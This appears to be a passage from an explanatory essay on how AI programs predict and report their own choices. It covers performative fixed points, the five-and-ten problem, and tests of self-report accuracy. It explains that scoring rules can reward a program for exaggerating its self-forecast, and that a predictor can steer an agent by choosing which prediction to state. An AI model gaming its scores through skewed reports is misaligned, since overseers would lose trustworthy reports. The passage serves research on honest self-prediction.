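If the program reports 0.4, the probability becomes 0.5, which makes the report false. Reporting 0.5 changes the probability to 0.55. A correct report must satisfy $r = 0.3 + 0.5r$, and the only solution is 0.6, which is called a fixed point. The program can find this value by repeatedly correcting its report before announcing it, since each correction halves the remaining error.

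This correct forecast may not describe the program's original leaning well. If the program would have chosen the canal flat with probability 0.5 had nobody asked, then the forecast of 0.6 is correct only because the program made the report.

Some programs have no correct report. Suppose a program picks the canal flat exactly when $r$ is below one half. If it reports less than one half, it is certain to pick the canal flat, so it should have reported 1. If it reports one half or more, it is certain not to pick it, so it should have reported 0.

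Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied this problem for published price forecasts, and Herbert Simon studied it for election polls in a paper of the same year. Because the public might react to a forecast, some people doubted that social scientists could ever publish a correct one. As Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a correct public forecast exists if the quantities involved are bounded and depend continuously on one another.

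For a single probability, the difference $f(r) - r$ cannot be negative when $r = 0$ or positive when $r = 1$. If $f$ is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the difference must therefore be zero for some $r$ from 0 to 1. The contrary program's probability jumps from 1 to 0 at one half, so it never equals the report. A program's probability of choosing a flat can vary continuously, even if an election result cannot because votes come in whole numbers.

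A correct report may exist and still be hard to find. Suppose the contrary program's probability falls steadily from 1 to 0 as its report rises from 0.49 to 0.51. A report of 0.5 is then correct, but a report of 0.499 leads to a probability of 0.55, and one of 0.501 to 0.45. Palacio-Vera notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecasters would have to know exactly how people respond to a forecast, including how far they believe it, and might never find the correct one. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not even exist in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

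There can also be several correct reports. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) give the example of a newspaper forecasting a bank run, where forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent could all prove correct, depending on how readers react. If the slope of $f$ stays within fixed limits strictly between −1 and 1, there is only one correct report, as in the example with 0.6. When there are several, whoever picks the report also influences the choice. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) make a similar point in *Embedded Agency*, where a predictor can control an agent by choosing which accurate prediction to tell it.

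Rewarding accuracy does not guarantee a correct report either. A common method penalises the squared gap between the report and the outcome, counting the canal flat as 1 and the hill flat as 0. If the report has no influence, the program does best by reporting its true probability. With $f(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r$, however, the expected penalty is

$$f(r)(1-r)^2 + \bigl(1-f(r)\bigr)r^2 = 0.3 - 0.1r$$

The correct report of 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.24. If the program reports 1 instead, it chooses the canal flat with probability 0.8, so the report is too high, but the expected penalty is only 0.20. The program does better by exaggerating because this makes its choice more predictable.

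Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the report with the best expected score is almost never exactly correct. One remedy is to train the program repeatedly on the outcomes that followed its previous reports, treating those outcomes as given. Its reports should then settle on or near a fixed point, because this method does not reward it for influencing the outcomes.

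### The five-and-ten problem

Knowing its own choice can also make an agent reason badly about the alternatives. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. It knows its own code, and before choosing, it looks for a proof of what it would get by taking each note. If it proves that taking the $5 would leave it better off, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

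If the agent searches for long enough, it finds a proof of the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0," although one would expect it to take the $10. To see why it finds this proof, suppose that one exists.

1. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of the statement is true.
3. It does not take the $10. In standard logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half is true as well.

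So if the statement has a proof, it is true, and the agent can prove this much about itself. Löb's theorem says that whenever one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement. If $P$ is the statement and $\Box P$ means that $P$ is provable, then

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

The agent can therefore prove the statement, and it takes the $5. Thinking for longer does not help.

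An agent that reasons with probabilities has a related problem. If it is certain that it won't take the $10, the usual formula for the probability of an outcome given that it does take the $10 requires dividing zero by zero.

An agent like this could announce "I'll take the $5" and be right every time, but it would be using a fact about its own choice as a reason to think that taking the $10 would be worse. Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that we lack a good formal account of how to think about options one knows one won't take, not to predict that future machines will make this mistake. People seem to manage it easily, since someone who knows she will take the $10 can still see what would happen if she took the $5.

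Adding a little uncertainty may not solve the problem. An agent that always turns left may believe that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and so expect turning right to go badly. Its designers could make it try each option occasionally and unpredictably to learn what happens. But a rare, unpredictable act may have different results from a regular one. For example, a security guard might get away with a single theft that nobody could have foreseen, but nobody would hire a guard who stole regularly.

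When a program is choosing between flats, designers can reduce the danger by keeping its forecast of its own choice out of its comparison of rent, space and travel time. Levi would approve of this separation, but evidentialists would object to it in Newcomb's problem.

### Testing a reporting agent

The most obvious test is to score reports against later choices. When the program reports a 70 per cent chance of taking a flat, it should take the flat about 70 per cent of the time. Its reports should also vary from choice to choice, because a program that always reported its average would pass the first check. But a good score is not enough, because the agent that takes the $5 would also get one, as would a program that was bound by its reports but had no insight into its earlier leaning.

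Comparing the program with an informed observer, such as a second model trained on the same information, tests for privileged access. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two models learned to predict their own behaviour much better, but neither predicted itself better than the other model did after training on the same data. Other comparisons have favoured self-reports. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour more than explanations by other models did, even stronger ones. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* also finds that, after training, models explain themselves better than other models do. But models that resembled the target also explained it better, so a near copy would be the hardest observer to beat. If the program does no better than the observer, Ruth can still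 use its reports, but she could equally well ask the observer.

Researchers can also change the model's leaning, say from 70 per cent for the canal flat to 50, and check whether its report changes to match. Ferrara compares real alterations with sham runs, in which nothing changes, and with random alterations that should disrupt the model about as much. These comparisons help rule out the possibility that the model always reports a change, or reports one after any disruption.

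A numerical confidence rating is worth collecting along with the yes-or-no answer. One of Ferrara's models gave the same answer every time, but it reported less confidence when he had altered its activity. Its confidence distinguished altered runs from sham runs about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Varying the wording should change the report only as much as it changes the choice. If presenting the rent difference as a loss makes the program less likely to take the canal flat, the likelihood it reports should fall by the same amount. If researchers reword only the request for a report and the program's choices stay the same, the report should stay the same.

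Finally, researchers should ask for a report in a randomly chosen half of the runs and compare the choices in the two halves. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from 50 to 60 per cent, they would need about 390 runs of each kind. They could also estimate $f$ by inserting different reports into the program's record and measuring how often it then chose the canal flat. But the program might disown an inserted report, as Lindsey's models often disowned an inserted word, so this method may underestimate the influence of real reports.
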